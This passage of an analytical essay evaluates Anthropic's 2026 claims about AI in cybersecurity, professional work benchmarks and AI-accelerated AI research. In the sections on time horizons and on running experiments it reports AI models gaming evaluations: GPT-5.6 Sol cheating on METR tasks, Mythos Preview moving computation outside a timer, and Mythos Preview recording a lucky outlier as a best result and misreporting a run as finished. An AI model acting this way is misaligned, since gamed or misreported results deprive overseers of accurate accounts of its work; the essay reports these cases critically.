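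Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the project had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because the companies were examining their own code and had good reason not to publish unfixed flaws.

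In Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real. They agreed that 1,094 were high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. This is worse than the result Anthropic gave in April, when reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. If the same proportions hold for the unchecked findings, the scan found about 3,900 severe flaws.

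Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

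Anthropic's explanation for the few patches is plausible. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time hadn't passed. Some also fix flaws without announcing the fixes. But Schneier is right that people must largely take the totals on trust. In April, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings. These will let people verify later that it had the findings at the time, but nobody can use them to judge the findings in the meantime.

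Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The bottleneck is worst in open-source projects, where a few volunteers may have to understand each report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Amodei anticipated this kind of problem in his 2024 essay, in which more intelligence adds little until something else speeds up.

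Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target people who haven't installed it. Turning a patch into an exploit used to require scarce expertise and often took weeks. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. If models find flaws faster than people can install the fixes, software could become less safe for a while, even if it ends up safer.

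### How much credit belongs to the model?

The number of published vulnerabilities rose sharply after Mythos Preview appeared. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If earlier models would have found many of the same flaws with that much funding, the rise is due more to spending than to progress in the models.

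The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program, but a defender could split the program into pieces and show each one to a cheap model. This could produce many false alarms. If a program has 10,000 harmless pieces and the model wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to sort through 100 false reports to find the real flaws.

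Good tools can make up for part of a weaker model's disadvantage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that less capable models in purpose-built systems have outperformed more powerful ones. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from Opus 4.6, and credited both better models and its own improved techniques, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

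The weakest result came from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project already used. This is a fair test of what Mythos Preview adds after other tools have been used, but not of its full ability, because there may have been almost nothing left to find.

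Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. It seems to raise fewer false alarms and judge severity better than earlier models, which could matter a great deal in practice because maintainers have to check the reports they receive. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, open-source projects mostly saw AI bug reports as "unwanted slop", which took almost no effort to produce but a lot of time to disprove. Maintainers save much of that time when a model can demonstrate the flaw it reports.

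### Weaknesses in cryptography

A program can implement an encryption method perfectly and still be insecure if the mathematics behind the method is weak. Finding such a weakness is closer to research than to checking code. All of the results below came after the March prediction.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages meant to resist future quantum computers. Experts had studied HAWK for two years. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. It cost about $100,000 in computing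 time. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their proposal from the US standards process.

The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that was weakened by removing some rounds of scrambling. Neither result affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler saving in effort, and even with a computer-checked proof, experts need to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one.

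In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less computation in 1024-bit RSA, a legacy version of a common encryption method, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reported that a forgery still took four billion queries and put the reduction in computation at a factor of 3.5. This is a real advance, but far smaller than the one against HAWK.

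The most important findings are also the hardest to assess. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

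The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the official US post-quantum standards. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume they needed to replace anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, another common method. Tsai (2026) quotes him in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, as well as a report that UK officials had confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

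Security experts had warned on 3 December that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. The joint statement is compatible with that, because a weakness can make an attack millions of times easier and still leave it far too difficult to carry out. But the findings are more than marketing, since two governments took them seriously and both companies now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

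### Has progress been far more dramatic?

Progress in security looks more dramatic in the nine months after the announcement than before it. The number of working Firefox exploits rose from two to 181 in about two months. In February, the notable results were programming mistakes that a good human researcher could have found. By December, AI models had helped to uncover previously unknown weaknesses in cryptography that much of the internet uses. The case for dramatic progress is weaker for finding ordinary software flaws, which is the ability Anthropic claimed in March, because Opus 4.6 was already good at it and nobody has separated the effect of better models from that of more spending.

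One jump is also not enough for a two-year prediction. If models were on Epoch AI's trend in March 2026 and are still seven months ahead of it in March 2028, they will have made 31 months of progress in 24, about 1.3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's wording suggests two possible thresholds, 1.5 times and 2.5 times, which would require leads of 12 months and three years. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks. The December findings suggest that the unreleased models are considerably stronger, but there is no public score to compare with the trend.

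## The claim that models can do a wide range of real work

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models could do many kinds of real work. This could mean that models pass tests built from professional tasks, that people use them at work, or that the models change how much workers produce and how many workers employers need. A model could do well on a bookkeeping test even if no bookkeepers use it, and an office could use a chatbot all day without getting more done. There is plenty of evidence on test performance, less on use at work, and very little that isolates AI's effect on output or jobs.

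### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about 1.5 hours a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

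The horizon of the best models used to double about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, and more recently it has doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Anthropic presents this as evidence that models are improving faster and faster. METR's longer record, which goes back to models from 2019, is better evidence of a speed-up than Anthropic's own three examples. In those examples, the horizon grew about 22-fold from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 but only eightfold from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6. That doesn't show a speed-up, and three models are too few to show a slowdown.

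*METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth even higher, at tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that developers can't keep multiplying the share of training compute they devote to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Raising that share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much compute even if the total stays the same. After that, the share can only double once more, so any growth beyond that has to come from a bigger total.

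If the horizon was 12 hours in March 2026, doubling every seven months would bring it to about 130 hours by March 2028, a little over three working weeks. Doubling every four months would bring it to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. The trends differ enough that people could tell which one was right well before the deadline, if someone could measure horizons that long.

METR's tasks are too short to test this. METR reported in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in the newer set take people 16 hours or more. Solving one more of those five would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points, so the confidence interval for Mythos Preview is wide.

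Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The result is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. So less than four months after Anthropic's prediction, it was no longer clear from time horizons whether the trend was continuing.

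METR has found similar growth in horizons outside software and related work, but from different starting levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in programming could have a horizon of a few minutes in some other kind of work. METR also found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

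### Office and freelance work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers a wider range of jobs. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, according to Epoch AI. The tasks, such as making a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent care clinic, take an expert seven hours on average. An expert in the field grades the model's work by comparing it with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picking the better one or declaring a tie.

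OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 equalled or beat the professional in 83.0% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. This is probably the best support for Anthropic's claim from the month Anthropic made it, though the model is a competitor's.

Good formatting may explain part of the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* pointed out that earlier models did much better on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs than on plain text, and suggested that layout sways the graders. Clients like good layout too, so the graders' preference is a problem only if layout hides mistakes in the content.

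It is hard to tell how much models have improved at these tasks since March. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, doesn't include GDPval results. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval. Its *All evaluations* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and rank competitors by who beats whom. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the three models are almost level. Their ratings cannot be converted into a success rate against professionals.

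Models do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, with over 6,000 hours of work and more than $140,000 in pay. The average project therefore takes a professional about 25 hours and pays about $600. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

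*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.17%, or 10 of 240 projects, which was about the state of the art when Anthropic made its prediction. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

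Some of this increase may come from a better set-up. For the July results, the testers gave agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had the improved set-up but scored only 8.3% and 6.3%, so much of Fable 5's result is probably due to the model.

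Even the improved work had obvious faults. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and none of the three Fable 5 projects that the Center displayed would pass as finished work. GPT-5.5, asked to redesign a bathroom, supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a grader would notice only by opening the file. An AI judge that the Center tried in place of people accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

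So around March 2026 the best models scored 83% on one test of professional work and 4% on another, although both tests count a tie with a professional as a success. The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. GDPval tasks mainly involve making documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects require specialised software for design, video or sound. The length of the projects seems to matter much less. Agents' success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall for projects that take people longer, so the Center couldn't calculate a meaningful time horizon. Models at the time could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

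### Code that a maintainer would accept

SWE-bench, for years a standard programming benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and runs the project's tests on its solution. In two years, models went from solving a few percent of the problems to solving nearly all of them. But code can pass every test and still be badly written, and METR found that high-scoring models often produced changes that a project's maintainers wouldn't accept.

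Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presented a benchmark for this problem in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set the criteria for accepting a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as a blocker. Other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the score.

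The grading combines ordinary tests with an AI model's review of the style and a check on which files the agent changed. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug.

In one task, the agent had to write a new function for warning messages and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see no difference, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made correct handling of long warnings a blocker, so this solution scored zero.

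In June 2026 Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. There is no March score because the benchmark didn't exist yet. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks that need larger changes and leave more requirements unstated. For example, a user reports a bug in one part of the program, and the agent should notice and fix the same bug in a similar part. Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Since an unacceptable solution scores zero and an acceptable one can score at most 100%, the model must have cleared all the blockers at least 45% of the time.

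The models' scores also differed more on the harder version. On the previous version, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%, a gap of about 10 points. The gap grew to 28 points on FrontierCode 2.0, where Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. Easier benchmarks can make a cheaper model look like a good substitute even if it would do much worse on loosely described work.

### Use at work

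The Economic Index, which Anthropic linked to in March, is good evidence that customers find the company's models worth using. But it covers only Anthropic's customers, so it can't show how much of an occupation's work involves AI, or how much those customers would have done without it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure measures adoption across the whole population, so it doesn't show how many people use AI for work or how much they rely on it. The report also estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year (about $500 per person) in consumer surplus from generative AI, the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay.

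### Jobs

Some companies name AI as the reason for layoffs, but their stated reasons aren't very reliable. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting poor sales. But some companies may cut jobs because of AI without saying so, and the count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised. Even if every attribution is correct, the number is small for the US, where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. At the same time, Stanford HAI reports that demand for AI skills is rising across sectors.

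An employer whose staff get more done with AI may also not replace people who leave, which wouldn't show up in counts of layoffs. To find such effects, researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted AI at different times, or similar occupations that differ in how much of the work AI can do. National job totals can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, such as changes in interest rates.

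### Why test scores are ahead of the economy

One explanation is that the tests leave out the hardest parts of a job. Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect models that score higher to be more useful. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole digital profession. For instance, preparing a spreadsheet makes a good test task, but an accountant also has to chase missing receipts, notice when a client's explanation doesn't make sense, and answer for the result if the tax authority objects.

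This is a strong argument about jobs, but Anthropic claimed only that its models could do a wide range of work. That was already true in March 2026 for self-contained tasks with a clear brief, though not for most freelance projects, which are also self-contained.

The time it takes to check an agent's work also matters. Suppose a project takes a professional 25 hours, checking an agent's attempt takes three, and a failed attempt is useless. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trying it first saves 25p − 3 hours on average. At Opus 4.6's 4.17% success rate, the professional loses about two hours per project. At Fable 5's 15.8%, the professional saves about one hour, and at 50% would save nine and a half. The three hours are invented, and in practice people can often repair a failed attempt, so the break-even point could be different. But the example shows how scores could rise for some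 time with little economic effect and then have a large effect within a few generations of models.

Others think the economy hasn't caught up with the models. Anthropic argues that businesses are still early in adopting today's models, and that major changes would follow even if the models stopped improving. In its view, a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Adoption takes time because a company has to test a model, decide which mistakes it can tolerate and reorganise the work around it. Many companies that became interested in GPT-5.4 in March 2026 might still have been running trials at the end of the year.

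Standard economic statistics would also leave out some of the benefit. GDP doesn't include consumer surplus, such as the evening someone saves when a free chatbot helps with their paperwork.

Slow adoption can explain weak economic results for years, so this explanation is hard to disprove. But if it is right, the companies that have adopted AI most thoroughly should already be getting much more done per worker. If they aren't, the problem is more likely to be in the models or the tests. AI companies are an obvious place to check, since their staff get the newest models first and know how to use them.

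## The claim that AI has begun to speed up AI development

When Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that its models had begun to speed up AI development, it was largely describing its own workplace. This claim matters more to the forecast than the ones about security and office work, because the more powerful form of compounding depends on it. The claim is modest, since any speedup, even 5%, would make it true.

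Researchers use "uplift" to mean how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. An uplift of 2 means the person gets twice as much done, and an uplift below 1 means AI slows them down. Progress also depends on compute for experiments, so if every researcher got twice as much done, progress would probably be less than twice as fast.

AI development is mostly a cycle of choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and judging the result. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model learns faster if it sees easy examples before hard ones. The researcher then has to decide how to measure difficulty, write a program that sorts the examples, train two small models, and work out whether any difference between them is real or luck. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way and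 points out that most benchmarks cover software engineering rather than generating and prioritising ideas. The evidence is therefore strongest for software engineering, the part of the work that models do best.

### The evidence in March

In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research so thoroughly that technology advanced too fast for anyone to manage. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of an entry-level researcher on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, but was still far from being able to do all of the company's AI research.

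Automated tests no longer helped much in determining whether a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal test set. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence.

Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the published summary, none of them thought this more likely than not. They said the model had "raw power" but lacked taste, couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task, and was bad at revising a plan when it learned something new. They estimated their own uplift at between 1.3 and 8, with a median of 2. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had been improving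 at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year, so any help from AI hadn't yet produced a visible speed-up.

The only randomised trial with a clear result found that AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed AI on some and banned it on the rest. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they believed it had saved them time, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points.

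Those developers used early-2025 models, so in August METR began another trial with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

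METR considered even these estimates unreliable, because developers had become so reluctant to work without AI that they were hard to study. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which METR had banned it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Participants who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

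If developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most, a trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time on three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 15% of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the other seven tasks, the trial will show no effect. METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers, and that AI was likely speeding them up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. But it called the data very weak evidence for the size of that change.

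METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gave a much higher estimate. It covered seven of METR's own technical staff, who used the agent Claude Code in January, and estimated that the tasks they used it for would have taken them between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity. People give an agent the tasks it does best, along with some they would otherwise have skipped, so saving 90% of the time on those tasks doesn't make someone ten times as productive.

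### METR's review of the staff survey

METR also examined the February risk assessment, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which came out in May, criticised the staff survey on several grounds:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%". Someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible.
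- Five of the 16 originally gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, which might have put pressure on them to lower their estimates. It reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.
- One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.
- The survey's wording hinted at the expected answer. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

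METR's more important objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because AI couldn't do all of the research. METR argued that progress could still become massively faster if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only set the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

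Most of these flaws would make Opus 4.6 look less capable than it was, so they don't weaken the claim that AI was speeding up research. METR's objection to the reasoning supports it, because a model can make researchers faster long before it can replace one. But METR also doubted that staff can judge how AI affects their work, and this applies equally to the median uplift of 2.

### Writing code

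The Anthropic Institute published much more data in June, in the essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, compared with a few percent before the release of Claude Code in February 2025. The number of lines that each engineer merged per day had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 but was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, which matters a little because output was already rising in 2025.

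Staff disagreed about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the essay. On the most open-ended tasks, such as finding out why a system slowed down, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another instance of Claude judged whether each session succeeded.

Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the problem for that long, so it didn't necessarily gain four years of work.

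Engineers at OpenAI seem to have had a similar experience. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change without AI, then added up the hours for each contributor and day. At the end of 2025, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on only 1% of working days. The share rose to 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second. Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The timing fits Anthropic's claim, since the sharp rise began in the quarter when Anthropic made it.

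### Running experiments

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

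The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model in April 2026, gives later results. Opus 4.5 averaged a 16.5-fold speed-up, Opus 4.6 averaged 34-fold, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold, which would cut an hour's run to about 70 seconds. So the best model Anthropic had released by March already achieved a far larger speed-up than a person does in a working day.

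The speedup depends heavily on how much waste there is in the starting code, and engineers have presumably removed most of it from the code they use for frontier models, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Anthropic excluded attempts in which Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. The remaining result is still impressive. Models are now better than people at trial and error when someone else has set the goal and a program can measure success.

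Claude also helps when experiments break. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

### Designing experiments and judging results

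The most ambitious demonstration, which Anthropic published in April, covered nearly the whole cycle. Agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is 0% if the strong model only matches its weak supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would when trained on correct answers. If those two results were 60% and 80% accuracy, for instance, an accuracy of 70% would score 50%, because it closes half the gap.

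Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, compared with perhaps 80 hours for two people working a normal week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Still, $18,000 is not much for a research project, and the agents needed almost nothing from people except direction.

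Models do particularly well on problems with a clear score. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning task whose solution depended on five key insights. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers also warned that this task might be unusually easy to automate because it gave fast and clear feedback.

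Mythos Preview was also weak at judging results in Anthropic's daily work. After it had finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a better measurement by luck. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result, although it had noted that the typical time was higher. On another occasion it mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. A human researcher who regularly misreported results like this would create more work for colleagues than they saved.

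Some of Anthropic's staff also overestimated Mythos Preview. Within weeks of getting access to it, they claimed that it had independently made major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that every contribution was real but either smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

### Choosing what to do next

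To measure judgment, Anthropic reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

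But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so many alternatives would have been better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold in general, a model would match researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were bad. Researchers presumably do better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% is decent evidence that models' judgment is improving, but it doesn't show that their judgment is better than a researcher's.

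AI has shown some signs of progress on larger choices. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment from 2025 in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with one worth testing. Anthropic accepts that people still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. It argues that this matters less than it seems, because breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

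In June 2026, Anthropic judged its new model Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5, another new model, was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers.

### Why self-reports overstate uplift

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found it plausible that many staff were doing their core work several times faster.

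Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company can tell what the 4x means. Respondents might have meant that last week's tasks would have taken them four weeks without AI. That is very different from saying that AI helps as much as having everyone think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, considered a fourfold speed-up in this second sense very unlikely, and its rough guess was about 1.55x.

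The two meanings differ in practice because AI changes which tasks people choose. If AI takes an hour to build an interactive chart that would have taken a person eight, the chart counts as an uplift of 8. But without AI, the researcher might have learned the same thing by looking at a table of numbers for five minutes.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

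The 2025 trial allows a crude correction to these estimates. An uplift of 4 means that work takes 25% as long as it would without AI. If people misjudge this by 40 percentage points, it really takes 65% as long, and the uplift is about 1.5. The same correction reduces February's median of 2 to 1.1, so a real gain of about 10% could feel like a doubling. There is no particular reason to expect Anthropic's staff to make the same error, since they have used these tools far more than the developers in the trial had.

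### What eight times as much code implies

Counting code avoids the problem of faulty self-assessment but introduces others. Engineers aren't five times as fast when Claude writes 80% of the code, because they spend time explaining what they want and checking what they get. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic wrote that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

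In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how large the uplift behind that increase could be. The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

Everything else includes thinking, reading, writing and talking to colleagues. The exponents are 0.5 because Kwa assumes researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

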